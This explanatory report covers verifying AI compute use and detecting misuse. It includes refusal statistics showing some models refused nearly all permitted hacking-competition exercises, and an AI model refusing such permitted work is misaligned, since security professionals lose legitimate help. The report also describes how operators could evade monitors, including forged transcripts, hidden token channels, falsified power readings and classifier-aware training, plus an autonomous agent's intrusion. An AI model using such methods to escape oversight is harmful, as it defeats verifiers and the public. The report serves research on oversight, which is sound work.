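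### A signal that exposes everyone

A measurement precise enough to reveal research on toxins would reveal other subjects too. McDonald and Bar Or used money laundering as their example, but they warn that a government could use the same method to find people discussing political dissent or their health. Ding and colleagues used patients' illnesses as examples. Nuriyev and Kulp, whose decoder reconstructed text from a collection that includes passwords, advise developers to protect records of expert choices as carefully as the text itself.

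After McDonald and Bar Or reported their findings, OpenAI and Microsoft tried to close these leaks by adding random amounts of meaningless text to the packets they send. In a test on one model, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. A regulator that wanted to find dangerous conversations from packet sizes would have to ask providers to leave out this protection, which would also make it easier for anyone else on the network to spy on the providers' users.

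For a mixture-of-experts model, a verifier with a complete record of which experts processed each token could recover most of the text, with some errors. Customers would lose almost as much privacy as if the verifier had read their prompts, and reading the prompts would identify the subject more accurately.

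## Cyber attack and cyber defence on the same model

Even a verifier who could read every prompt would sometimes struggle to tell cyber attack from cyber defence. Anyone who wants to repair or exploit a flaw in a program has to find it first, and AI agents now do much of the searching for both purposes. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its instructions, such as to open a file or run a test, and returns the results.

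### How an agent looks for flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to search for unknown security flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet access, and started Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding tool. The prompt amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and repeated this until it could write a bug report or concluded that there was no flaw.

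The researchers ran many copies of the model at once. To stop them all finding the same bug, they had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain flaws, then gave each copy a different file, starting with the highest-rated. A final agent checked whether the reported flaws were real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw, which was 27 years old, cost under $50, but nobody could have picked out that run in advance.

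Most of the tools in such a search run on ordinary processors. The AI chip only processes the latest result and generates the next instruction. While the tool runs, the chip is idle or handles other users' requests.

### The same loop in ordinary programming

Programmers' agents work the same way. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their daily work. In the median call to the model, the chip had about 119,000 tokens of earlier text in its cache, read 875 new tokens and generated 214. Generating that many tokens takes less than five seconds at the median speed measured for Claude. About nine in ten calls followed a tool's result rather than a message from a person, so long stretches of unsupervised work are normal.

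Researchers who measure how well AI can attack computers often use these same tools. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex against simulated networks, with limits of 150 steps to break into a website and 500 to move through the network behind it. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 10% of sessions had more than 135 steps that followed a tool's result, and 1% had more than 1,107.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested models on 39 exercises from hacking competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately flawed programs. Dividing their total costs by the number of attempts allows a rough comparison with everyday programming:

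| Work | Tool calls | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack exercise with GPT-5.5, average | 21 | $0.36 |
| Attack exercise with Claude Opus 4.8, average | 24 | $0.81 |
| Attack exercise with DeepSeek v4 Flash, average | 145 | $0.42 |
| Coding session, median | 25 | $0.61 |
| Coding session, average | 101 | $9.70 |

Real attacks can take much longer than these exercises. But on the same exercises, the number of tool calls varied about sevenfold between models, so a verifier who counted calls would learn more about which model was running than about what it was being used for. Token counts are also noisy. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which two runs of an identical prompt differed 30-fold in tokens, although the paper's own repeated runs varied far less.

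A large search for flaws runs many sessions in parallel, which is more distinctive than anything in a single session, but large software companies do the same. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) counted 35,037 sessions in one day of records from a single coding service.

Monitoring outgoing connections can miss the search for flaws, which doesn't require contact with the victim's computers, as Anthropic's isolated containers show. The attack itself does require contact, but the connections come from the machine that runs the agent's tools. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company selling access to a model sees the text that goes in and out, but not what the agent does elsewhere. A cloud provider that hosts the tools could see the connections, but a security company hired to test a client's defences would make similar ones.

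### Mythos Preview and HAWK

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company worried most that the model could turn flaws into working attack components and combine those into complete attacks. Carlini and colleagues note that the improvements that made the model better at exploiting flaws also made it better at repairing them. Anthropic therefore gave access to about 50 selected organisations that build or maintain important software.

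Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month these partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and in June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. If a verifier had found a thousand agents looking for flaws that spring, the agents might well have been working for a defender.

A single result from Anthropic's work on HAWK was similarly ambiguous. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message is authentic. It was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that several Mythos Preview agents had found while working with one researcher, who was not an expert in this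 kind of cryptography. The agents read published papers, proposed ideas to one another, and tested them with mathematical software.

The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. Recovering a secret key for the smallest version was expected to take about 2^64 operations and now takes about 2^38, which is about 67 million times fewer. Larger keys remain impractical to break. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

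A meter would probably not have shown anything unusual. Spread evenly over 60 hours, the cost is about $1,700 an hour, the same as 170 of Zhu and colleagues' average coding sessions. A company with a few hundred programmers could spend that much. If all the money had gone on computation, at the earlier rate of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, it would have bought 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 1.4% of the EU threshold, which in any case counts only training.

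Anthropic reports that the model generated about a billion tokens in roughly a week during a companion project, an attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. That averages about 1,650 tokens per second, about as much as 35 coding sessions would produce if they generated text without a break.

An attacker could have done the HAWK work by running the chips for the same 60 hours, with the same contexts and the same number of agents. The prompts could have been the same too, since cryptographers test a scheme by trying to break it. Afterwards, though, an attacker would have kept the flaw secret and hoped that people would start using HAWK. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that Anthropic instead sent its result to HAWK's designers in June and published it in July, and that the designers withdrew the scheme.

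### How misuse has come to light

AI companies have published accounts of real attackers who used their models. Most of the evidence that exposed these attackers came from the content of their conversations. In a 2025 report, Anthropic described classifiers that examine what users ask and what the model answers, and software that summarises large numbers of conversations so that investigators can look for patterns.

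In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators identified them. Four-fifths of the actors had misused Claude Code, so the choice of tool was a weak indicator of how dangerous they were. The range of methods they asked about was also a weak indicator, with a correlation of only 0.27 with the researchers' risk score (1 would be a perfect correlation).

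The highest-risk actors "often appear ordinary" in the type and volume of techniques they use, according to Guru and colleagues. The actor behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum risk score, although dozens of medium-risk actors had used about as many techniques. This actor stood out because it had built software that let the model carry out successive stages of an intrusion without waiting for a person. A verifier might notice long runs without human input, but ordinary programming also involves them.

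Anthropic also uses probes, which are classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it processes text. *Project Glasswing*, an outside summary of the system card (safety report) for Mythos Preview, says that probes monitored the programme's partners for misuse but did not block them. Probes come closest to detecting misuse in the computation itself. But they work because the numbers represent the meaning of the text, and running one requires access to the inside of the model, which a power meter or a count of operations does not provide.

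*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) suggests that attacks are much harder to detect without access to content. Zavrak trained classifiers to recognise sessions in which somebody had tampered with an agent's tool calls. On tasks absent from the training data, classifiers given the tool names, the length of the results and a numerical code for each call's settings scored about 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers given the text of the calls and results scored at least 0.89. When the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, the score without content rose to 0.90, mostly because the classifier had learned to recognise the tasks.

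Zavrak's attackers were manipulating somebody else's agent, so his scores don't show how well a classifier would recognise an agent whose owner is the attacker. All the attacks in this test also targeted one model, while the harmless sessions came from eight, which may have made the classes easier to separate. A chip provider would usually have less information than even his weaker classifier, because it would not see tool names. Encrypted traffic can leak a conversation's topic, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a method that recognises which agent produced the traffic, but attackers and programmers often use the same agent.

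#### Accounts and outsiders

Some misuse is easier to see across accounts than within one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba to collect Claude's answers as training data for its own models. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 860 requests a day, roughly the number of model calls in ten average coding sessions, so many of them might have looked unremarkable by volume alone. But the accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and borrowed home internet connections. A cloud provider could also collect this kind of evidence about its customers and how they pay.

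Other cases began with outside information. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner. The company says it may see such an operation while the operators are preparing it, but can no longer see it once they publish the material.

Victims have the opposite problem. In 2026, an autonomous agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chocron and colleagues report that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but could not tell from the traffic whose agent it was. OpenAI had separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations, and the two companies identified the source only when their investigations connected. To link such investigations faster, Chocron and colleagues propose that an authority place distinctive text where the agent will read it, then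 ask AI companies to search their logs for that text, which would again rely on content.

The content of prompts and responses can also fail to reveal misuse. Anthropic describes a network of dating apps on which Claude posed as more than 4,700 people over two weeks. The instructions read like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed that the apps' operator was charging customers who believed they were talking to humans. In biology, Anthropic concluded that no classifier could reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that it would also need to check who its users were and which institutions they belonged to.

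Sometimes even that would not be enough. One extortionist in the same report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies they had also broken into and extorted.

### Permitted work that the filters block

Guru and colleagues analysed only accounts that Anthropic had already banned, so their study can't show how often the safeguards stop innocent users. Zavrak cites another detector, based on records of agents' actions, that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

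Kassianik and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the leading AI companies' own filters. They had each model attempt 39 competition exercises three times. Such exercises are legal and common in the training of security professionals, but their methods resemble those of a real attack. The researchers also gave the models a defensive task, answering questions about a simulated company's security records after an intrusion, with 93 attempts in all.

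| Model | Refused attack exercises | Refused defensive questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 of 117 | 5 of 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 of 117 | 0 of 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 of 117 | 0 of 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 117 | 2 of 93 |

The strictest safeguards distinguished investigating an attack from practising one fairly well, but they almost always refused the practice even though it was permitted. These refusals may not be false positives, because the companies may have intended to block all such work unless users had proved their identity. The refusal counts are approximate because the researchers identified refusals partly by searching for typical phrases.

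The effect on a security professional is the same either way. Anthropic addresses this with its Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved professionals work without some of the safeguards. According to Guru and colleagues, the company blocks some requests outright, such as requests to develop ransomware, and sends riskier dual-use work through this programme. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to expand it. Approval depends on the applicant's identity and profession, which no measurement of a chip can reveal.

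### Volume as a reason to ask

Content-based detection doesn't work when nobody can read the content, which is often the case. Cloud providers have promised their customers not to look at it. A company that sells access to a model may have agreed not to keep a customer's prompts, and Anthropic found users in hostile states abusing such agreements.

The gap is widest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on rented chips. No AI company then has a log of the prompts. The proposal by Chocron and colleagues excludes this case. Such models are already useful to attackers. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86% of the competition exercises and refused none. Before an attack reaches its victim, the chip provider may be the only outsider with any record of the work.

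That provider could ask the customer about the workload and check the answer, as Heim and colleagues proposed. If the customer claimed to run a chatbot for a furniture shop, the provider would expect short conversations and less activity at night. Hundreds of sessions with very long contexts, running at full load around the clock, would be a good reason to ask again. Anthropic describes attackers who kept agents researching flaws day and night. But if the customer had said from the start that it was running coding agents, the same measurements would fit its answer.

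A sudden change in one account's use is probably a better trigger than a fixed limit, particularly for detecting theft. The provider can ask the owner whether the extra work is theirs, and an honest owner has good reason to answer. In several of Anthropic's cases, attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and charge it to the customer's account. One thief used a victim's key for about three weeks. The change is harder to spot when the owner is a heavy user. A political hacker who ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys mixed the requests with the owners' normal traffic.

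Legitimate use can also jump. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that programming tasks done by agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical reasoning problem answered in one go. A company that gave its programmers agents for the first time might therefore look more suspicious than one whose key had been stolen.

It is also hard to set a spending limit that catches attackers without flagging many programmers. A provider that questioned customers who spent more than $50,000 in a week would have noticed work on the scale of the HAWK project but missed the $20,000 search of OpenBSD. Questioning everyone whose session cost more than $178 would flag 1% of the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded. At that rate, the service with 35,037 sessions a day would have to make about 350 enquiries daily. Nearly all of these would be false alarms because attackers are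 so rare, and an attack as cheap as the competition exercises would still go unnoticed.

A provider with a few dozen very large customers could ask each one about its work. It would need evidence from outside the data centre to support the answers, such as a client's written permission to test its systems or a record of flaws reported to those who can fix them. As with password cracking, permission makes much of this work legal. Such documents would be enough in most cases, but the extortionist who claimed those rewards might also have been able to provide genuine records.

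## Checking declared work by running it again

A verifier could require a customer to declare the code, the data, the model's weights, and which chips ran each job and when, rather than accept the single sentence a customer may give when a provider asks what a workload is for. The verifier could then rerun part of the job on chips it trusts and check whether the results match.

### Accounting for the chips' time

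A verifier with a declaration has to check that the declared jobs ran as described and account for nearly all the available chip time, whereas a classifier has to infer what a job is from its outward signs. A hidden job can draw the verifier's attention even if it doesn't look like training, because it uses chip time that the operator can't otherwise explain.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 H200s for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days. It declares jobs that took 870,000 chip-days, and the verifier confirms them. Even at top speed with 8-bit numbers, the chips could have performed only about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the other 30,000 chip-days. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 20 times that, so the verifier can rule one out at this site without knowing what the chips did in the unexplained time.

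A dishonest operator would therefore try to fill the gap by declaring work it never did. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could declare the same job twice, submit code containing steps it never ran, or claim that a large model wrote answers that a program using less compute had predicted. The verifier could search for duplicates and ask for the large model's intermediate results, which the other program would not have produced.

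Re-execution also works for non-AI jobs. A verifier could restart a physics simulation from a saved state and compare the result with the next saved state, or repeat the analysis of a few randomly chosen molecules from a drug search.

### Snapshots and transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check large training runs. First, software built into each chip pauses the chip at random moments, about once every ten days in the paper's example, and copies the weights in its memory to the operator's storage. The software also computes a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights change but does not reveal them. The chip keeps the hash or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. Because the operator can't predict when the chip will pause, it can't swap in harmless weights beforehand.

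In a large training run, each chip holds only some of the weights. But even that share contains millions of numbers, and a different run would almost certainly not produce the same ones.

The operator also keeps a transcript of each run, containing the code, the settings, the data in the order they were used, and checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved at intervals). The operator gives the verifier hashes of the transcript, so it can't change the transcript later without being caught.

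Inspectors then choose chips at random from a register of all the chips the operator owns. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For every hash, the operator must supply a transcript of the run that produced the hashed weights.

Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier repeats only a few segments. A computer in a secure facility loads one checkpoint, trains it on the listed data for the listed number of steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If a run lasted 60 days and the operator saved 1,000 checkpoints, each segment would cover about 86 minutes of training, and repeating one would take about a thousandth of the run's computation.

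#### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Suppose an operator owns 1,000 chips and secretly trains on 100 of them for 30 days. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, each of the 100 has a 95% chance of logging at least one during the run (1 − e^−3). A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 9.5% chance of exposing the run (0.1 × 0.95). If inspectors check n chips, the chance that none of them exposes the run is about 0.905^n, which falls below 10% at 24 chips. If the operator owned 10,000 chips and used the same 100, the inspectors would need to check 242.

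Larger runs are easier to catch because they involve more chips. For an operator with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. For a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 60 inspections a year would be enough. These figures count only snapshots taken after the run has passed the legal limit, since earlier ones could also come from a run that stopped before reaching it. The calculation therefore applies to runs of at least twice the limit, and a regulator could set the limit lower to catch smaller runs.

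Shavit finds that using fewer chips for longer lowers an operator's chance of being detected by less than 5%. The reduction is small because inspectors would visit more times before the run ended.

He also estimated the work needed to monitor the whole world for runs of 10^25 FLOP. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 of them a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. For the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten report, the number of inspectors would roughly double.

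The scheme still requires classifying some workloads. A chip that simulates the climate has no model weights to log, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to use the chip's software to distinguish such a job from training. He would exempt some chips until someone finds a way. Baker and colleagues would have operators declare their other work too, and the verifier would repeat samples of it, which would leave fewer chips unchecked.

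#### Forged transcripts

A dishonest operator might invent a transcript that leads to the logged weights. For instance, it could report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate with a known program.

An operator could also join the records of two different runs. Only the segment with the join would fail when rerun, so a verifier who reran 10 of 1,000 segments would have a 1% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend checking every segment with tests that need little compute, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights or for signs that the model has memorised the data it supposedly just saw.

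A supposed training program could simply replace the weights with values hidden in the data, and it would still give the expected result every time the verifier ran it. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring all training code to follow the usual sequence of forward pass, backward pass and update, and having the verifier recalculate the gradients with its own program.

Operators could also log a hash of their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know which weights the chips will record. This is hard to do with reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data as it learns.

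Researchers have defeated earlier versions of segment checking, and Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem. But the operator must commit to a transcript before it knows what tests the verifier will run, which gives the verifier an advantage.

### Four checks and six layers

Even a perfect test of transcripts would miss work done in an undeclared data centre. Baker and colleagues give a verifier two goals, each with two checks. To show that declared uses comply with the rules, it must confirm that the declarations are true and that the declared work is allowed. To show that there are no undeclared uses, it must account for the chips in known data centres and rule out large hidden ones. A violator would choose whichever check is easiest to evade, so the system is roughly as reliable as its weakest check.

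They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle perform all four checks:

| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of what they ran | Present chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Full coverage requires redesigned network hardware |
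| Analog sensors | Power and similar readings show whether declared work, checked by re-execution, explains the chips' activity | Readings are imprecise |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Employees contradict the declaration | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

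Sensors can't find hidden data centres, so Baker and colleagues would combine them with tracking chips from the factory onwards.

The three layers that rely on people could be ready soonest. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, and a secret project of that size would have many potential informants. But a government could use a smaller, carefully chosen team, and AI may reduce the number of people it needs. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

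### Recording what enters and leaves

A secretly trained model is of little use if neither the model nor its answers can leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would make it hard to get either out unnoticed. The device would sit on every data connection between the chips and the outside world, usually just inside the point where incoming messages are decrypted.

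The device would hash all data passing in either direction and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the original data. Later, the verifier could pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching prompts and answers to a secure facility. The facility would run the declared model on the prompts and check that it produced data with the same hash. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

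An operator might hide messages in places the hashes don't cover, such as the spare fields of a data packet or the gaps between packets. The device would overwrite those fields and release packets on a fixed schedule. Some fields have to contain unpredictable numbers for security, and whoever chose them could use them to send a message. The two sides would therefore choose these numbers together. Each would commit to a secret number before seeing the other's, and the device would use a combination of the two.

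The verifier and the operator don't have to trust the same processor. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light between two fibres, would give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends. The operator could confirm that the verifier received only hashes, and the verifier could confirm that the outgoing traffic had been cleaned as agreed.

Hashes can still reveal too much if they cover too little data. If each hash covered one token in a standard template, the verifier could compute the hashes of all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many messages together.

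Nobody has built the device. The researchers' Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. A single connection at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, some 2,600 times as much. The researchers point out that each component already exists and that stock exchanges use similar equipment to record trades. The design assumes that guards and inspectors have blocked every other way for data to leave, including radio signals and signals sent through the power lines.

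### When the same job gives different results

Both schemes rely on getting the same result twice, which is hard because computers round numbers after each step, so the order of addition can change the total. With four digits of precision, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. An AI chip divides long sums among many circuits, and the order of addition can depend on the software, the type of chip and how many requests the chip is processing together.

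In training, these differences accumulate from step to step. Shavit would therefore accept a segment if rerunning it gave a result close enough to the recorded checkpoint. Shorter segments leave less time for differences to accumulate, but the operator has to save more checkpoints.

In inference, a tiny difference in the computation can make the model choose another token. If a verifier tolerates such differences, the operator can send a hidden message by choosing among the acceptable answers. Cankaya and colleagues, drawing on an earlier study, estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens per second, the leak would total 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

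This problem may be solvable. Cankaya and colleagues cite work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showing that inference gives identical results when the chips, software and batch size are the same. They also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that keeps results identical even when the batch size changes, apparently with little loss of speed. An operator would still have to record its software versions and how it divided the model among chips, and the verifier would need the same type of chip or an accurate imitation of it. Imitating an AI chip in software is possible but extremely slow, and one expert told Baker and colleagues that it would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the chip.

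### Storage and secrecy

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data a year. They estimate that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Most of the volume comes from the standard template sent with every token, so storing the tokens more efficiently would take far less space.

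Training checkpoints take less storage. A checkpoint of Llama 3 would be about 4.9 terabytes at 12 bytes per weight, which covers the 32-bit weights and Adam's two running averages. A thousand of them would fit on about €87,000 worth of the same drives.

The record's contents are a bigger problem than its size. It would include every user's conversations for a year, but some AI companies have agreed not to keep their customers' prompts. The transcripts would include model weights and training methods that a rival would want to steal.

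Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small group of chips with no outside connection. The operator brings its data to the cluster, which checks the data against the hashes, repeats the chosen work and reports only whether the work passed. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and run the machines while the operator guards the room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave.

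Such a facility would be hard to make acceptable to rival states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order." The verifier may need the same chips as the operator to reproduce its results, but might not trust their manufacturer. The cluster would also have to be fairly large, because repeating one 86-minute segment of training on a hundredth of the original chips would take about six days. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss an alternative that would verify the work through attestation by the operator's own chips.

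### Checking a declaration without repeating the work

Re-execution takes a lot of computation, so a verifier might first use a lighter check to decide which work to re-run. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a check that compares a chip's electric current with recordings of the current during the work its operator has declared. He recorded an H200 chip in three states: idle, reading prompts, and generating text with a small language model of 168 million weights. He fitted a program to these recordings, which included no examples of training, and it raised an alarm at anything that didn't match them.

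The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which he alternated training with declared inference, typically within three seconds. It did better than the classifiers described earlier did on some unfamiliar disguises, probably because hidden work had to resemble a few specific activities, not just look unlike training. However, Kimpson did not test disguises adjusted to fool this particular program.

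The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, although a single alarm is a poor basis for an estimate. Recordings from a busy commercial server would also vary much more than Kimpson's, so the verifier would need a wider range of examples.

An operator could sabotage the method by secretly training while the verifier made its reference recordings. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the reference windows lay above it. When he added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 reference windows, the threshold rose so far that the program missed all the training in a job that shared the chip with inference. The program didn't raise more alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have had no warning.

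Measuring a chip's current can at best confirm that the chip is doing the kind of work its operator declared. To find out which model or data the chip used, a verifier would still have to rerun some of the work. Kimpson's method could help the verifier choose which chips to examine, and rerunning work would let the verifier use a power meter to set a tighter limit on how much work could be hidden.

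### Testing rules about content

Inside a trusted cluster, the verifier's programs can examine the code and data directly, so a rule can refer to what the data are about. Shavit's example is checking whether a language model's training text includes code for attacking software. For the two companies fine-tuning on vaccine and toxin papers, a program could read the papers and report which company used which.

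The same method could have enforced the former US threshold for models trained "mainly" on biological sequences. A program could classify 10,000 randomly chosen passages of equal length from the declared data, which would usually estimate the biological share to within one percentage point. It could also search the data for the genomes of particular viruses, such as those Evo 2's developers left out of its training data. The verifier would learn only whether the model complied.

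An operator might try to disguise forbidden data, for example by encoding DNA sequences as ordinary-looking text. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the statistics of the data are normal, tracing samples to their sources, or having another AI model inspect them. The operator could prepare for known tests, but if the tests were secret, it might worry that they were designed to steal information. Limiting the tests' output to "pass" or "fail" would allow them to reveal very little.

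Somebody still has to decide what the tests should look for. Baker and colleagues call this a critical open challenge, because a rule about operations or test scores may not capture the harm it is meant to prevent. A list of forbidden viruses would also flag vaccine developers unless the rule exempted them, and the verifier would then have to judge who deserved an exemption. Even in a sealed facility, the prompts from the HAWK project would not have shown whether the researchers meant to report the flaw or exploit it.

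Small violations are also likely to go undetected. Baker and colleagues limit their framework to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, partly because random samples and imprecise measurements can't reliably reveal anything much smaller. They note that a verifier might enforce a rule about 90% of a model's training data but not one about all of it. If an operator trained on undeclared data about a forbidden virus during one of 1,000 segments, a verifier who repeated ten segments at random would have a 1% chance of including that one.

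The 10,000 H200s in the accounting example provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the verifier could account for 99% of that time, 216,000 chip-hours would remain unexplained. Fine-tuning the smaller Evo 2 on 30 million letters of DNA would take less than one chip-hour, so it could fit within the unexplained time. Shavit's snapshots would probably miss it too, since a chip that logs its weights once every ten days on average has a 0.4% chance of doing so in a given hour.

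## On-chip governance: trusted readings and built-in limits

Shavit's snapshots depend on software inside the chip, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier depends on the chip's sensors. An operator that owns the data centre could falsify the snapshots and the sensor readings, unless the chips produced readings that their owner couldn't forge. Some researchers also want to build chips that slow down or block certain workloads.

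### Readings that the owner cannot forge

The chip's firmware, the basic software that runs the chip, reads the power sensor. A driver on the host computer fetches the reading from the firmware, and a monitoring program sends it over the network to the verifier. An operator could change the reading in the driver, in the monitoring program or on the network.

Rahman and Tajdari say their classifier needs three protections against such an operator. The monitoring program must get its readings through a path that the operator can't alter. The chip must sign its messages so that nobody can substitute other readings in transit. The verifier must be able to confirm that the monitoring software is the approved version, since an operator could otherwise install a classifier that labels every workload as inference.

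Attestation is meant to provide these protections. O'Gara and colleagues describe a security module inside the chip that creates two linked numbers, a private key that never leaves the module and a public key that the verifier receives in advance. The module signs each set of readings with the private key. The verifier uses the public key to check that the readings came from that chip and that nobody has changed them since.

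An operator could still replay signed readings from permitted work. To prevent this, the verifier sends a new random number with each request and the chip includes it in the message it signs, so a replayed message would contain the wrong number.

Secure boot protects the software by making the chip check the signature on its firmware at startup and refuse to load an altered version. The firmware can check the next program in the same way, and the chip can add hashes of the loaded programs to its signed report. Ideally, the monitoring program would run in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the machine's other software can't read or change.

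Nvidia's H100 already has some of these features. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia fuses keys into the chip during manufacture, and the chip has secure boot and can produce attestation reports. But Nvidia designed them to protect customers who share a cloud, whereas here the attacker may be the chip's owner, who has physical access to it. The article rates attestation as near-term if it builds on existing commercial features, but says that a version that can resist governments still needs research and development.

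*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic about current chips. It reports that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. Researchers have repeatedly broken the trusted execution environments in Intel and AMD processors, and have broken Nvidia's at low cost. Nvidia itself says its version isn't meant to withstand advanced physical attacks.

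Even a perfect signature proves only which chip sent a reading, not that the reading is true. Some owners of gaming GPUs solder an extra resistor next to the one that the chip uses to sense current. The chip then underestimates its power draw, which lets it draw more. An operator hiding a training run could use the same trick, and the chip would sign the wrong number. Signatures also can't reveal chips that send no reports, so the verifier needs a register of all the chips that should be reporting.

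If the classifier runs on the operator's machines, the verifier must also keep it secret. Rahman and Tajdari tested an evader that had a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy's estimated probability that it was training was below 30%. Such tactics escaped detection up to 94% of the time until the researchers retrained the classifier on them.

### Measuring without trusting the chip

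A verifier can avoid these problems by using its own instruments. The operator can't change a current probe's readings by altering software, but it could rewire the power supply or add a battery, so someone would have to inspect the cables. Monfared and colleagues tried giving the chip a task and timing its answer, which takes longer if the chip is busy with something else. This method needs neither a probe nor accurate reports from the chip.

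| Method | What the verifier relies on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Signed chip readings | The chip's sensors, keys and firmware | Readings from nine Nvidia GPU models, without the protections |
| Current probe | Its own probe and unaltered wiring | A single H200 |
| Smart plug at the wall | Its own plug and unaltered wiring | One desktop computer with a gaming GPU, to check the chip's power readings |
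| Timed tasks | Knowledge of how fast that type of chip can work | An H100 and a T4, a much older and smaller GPU |

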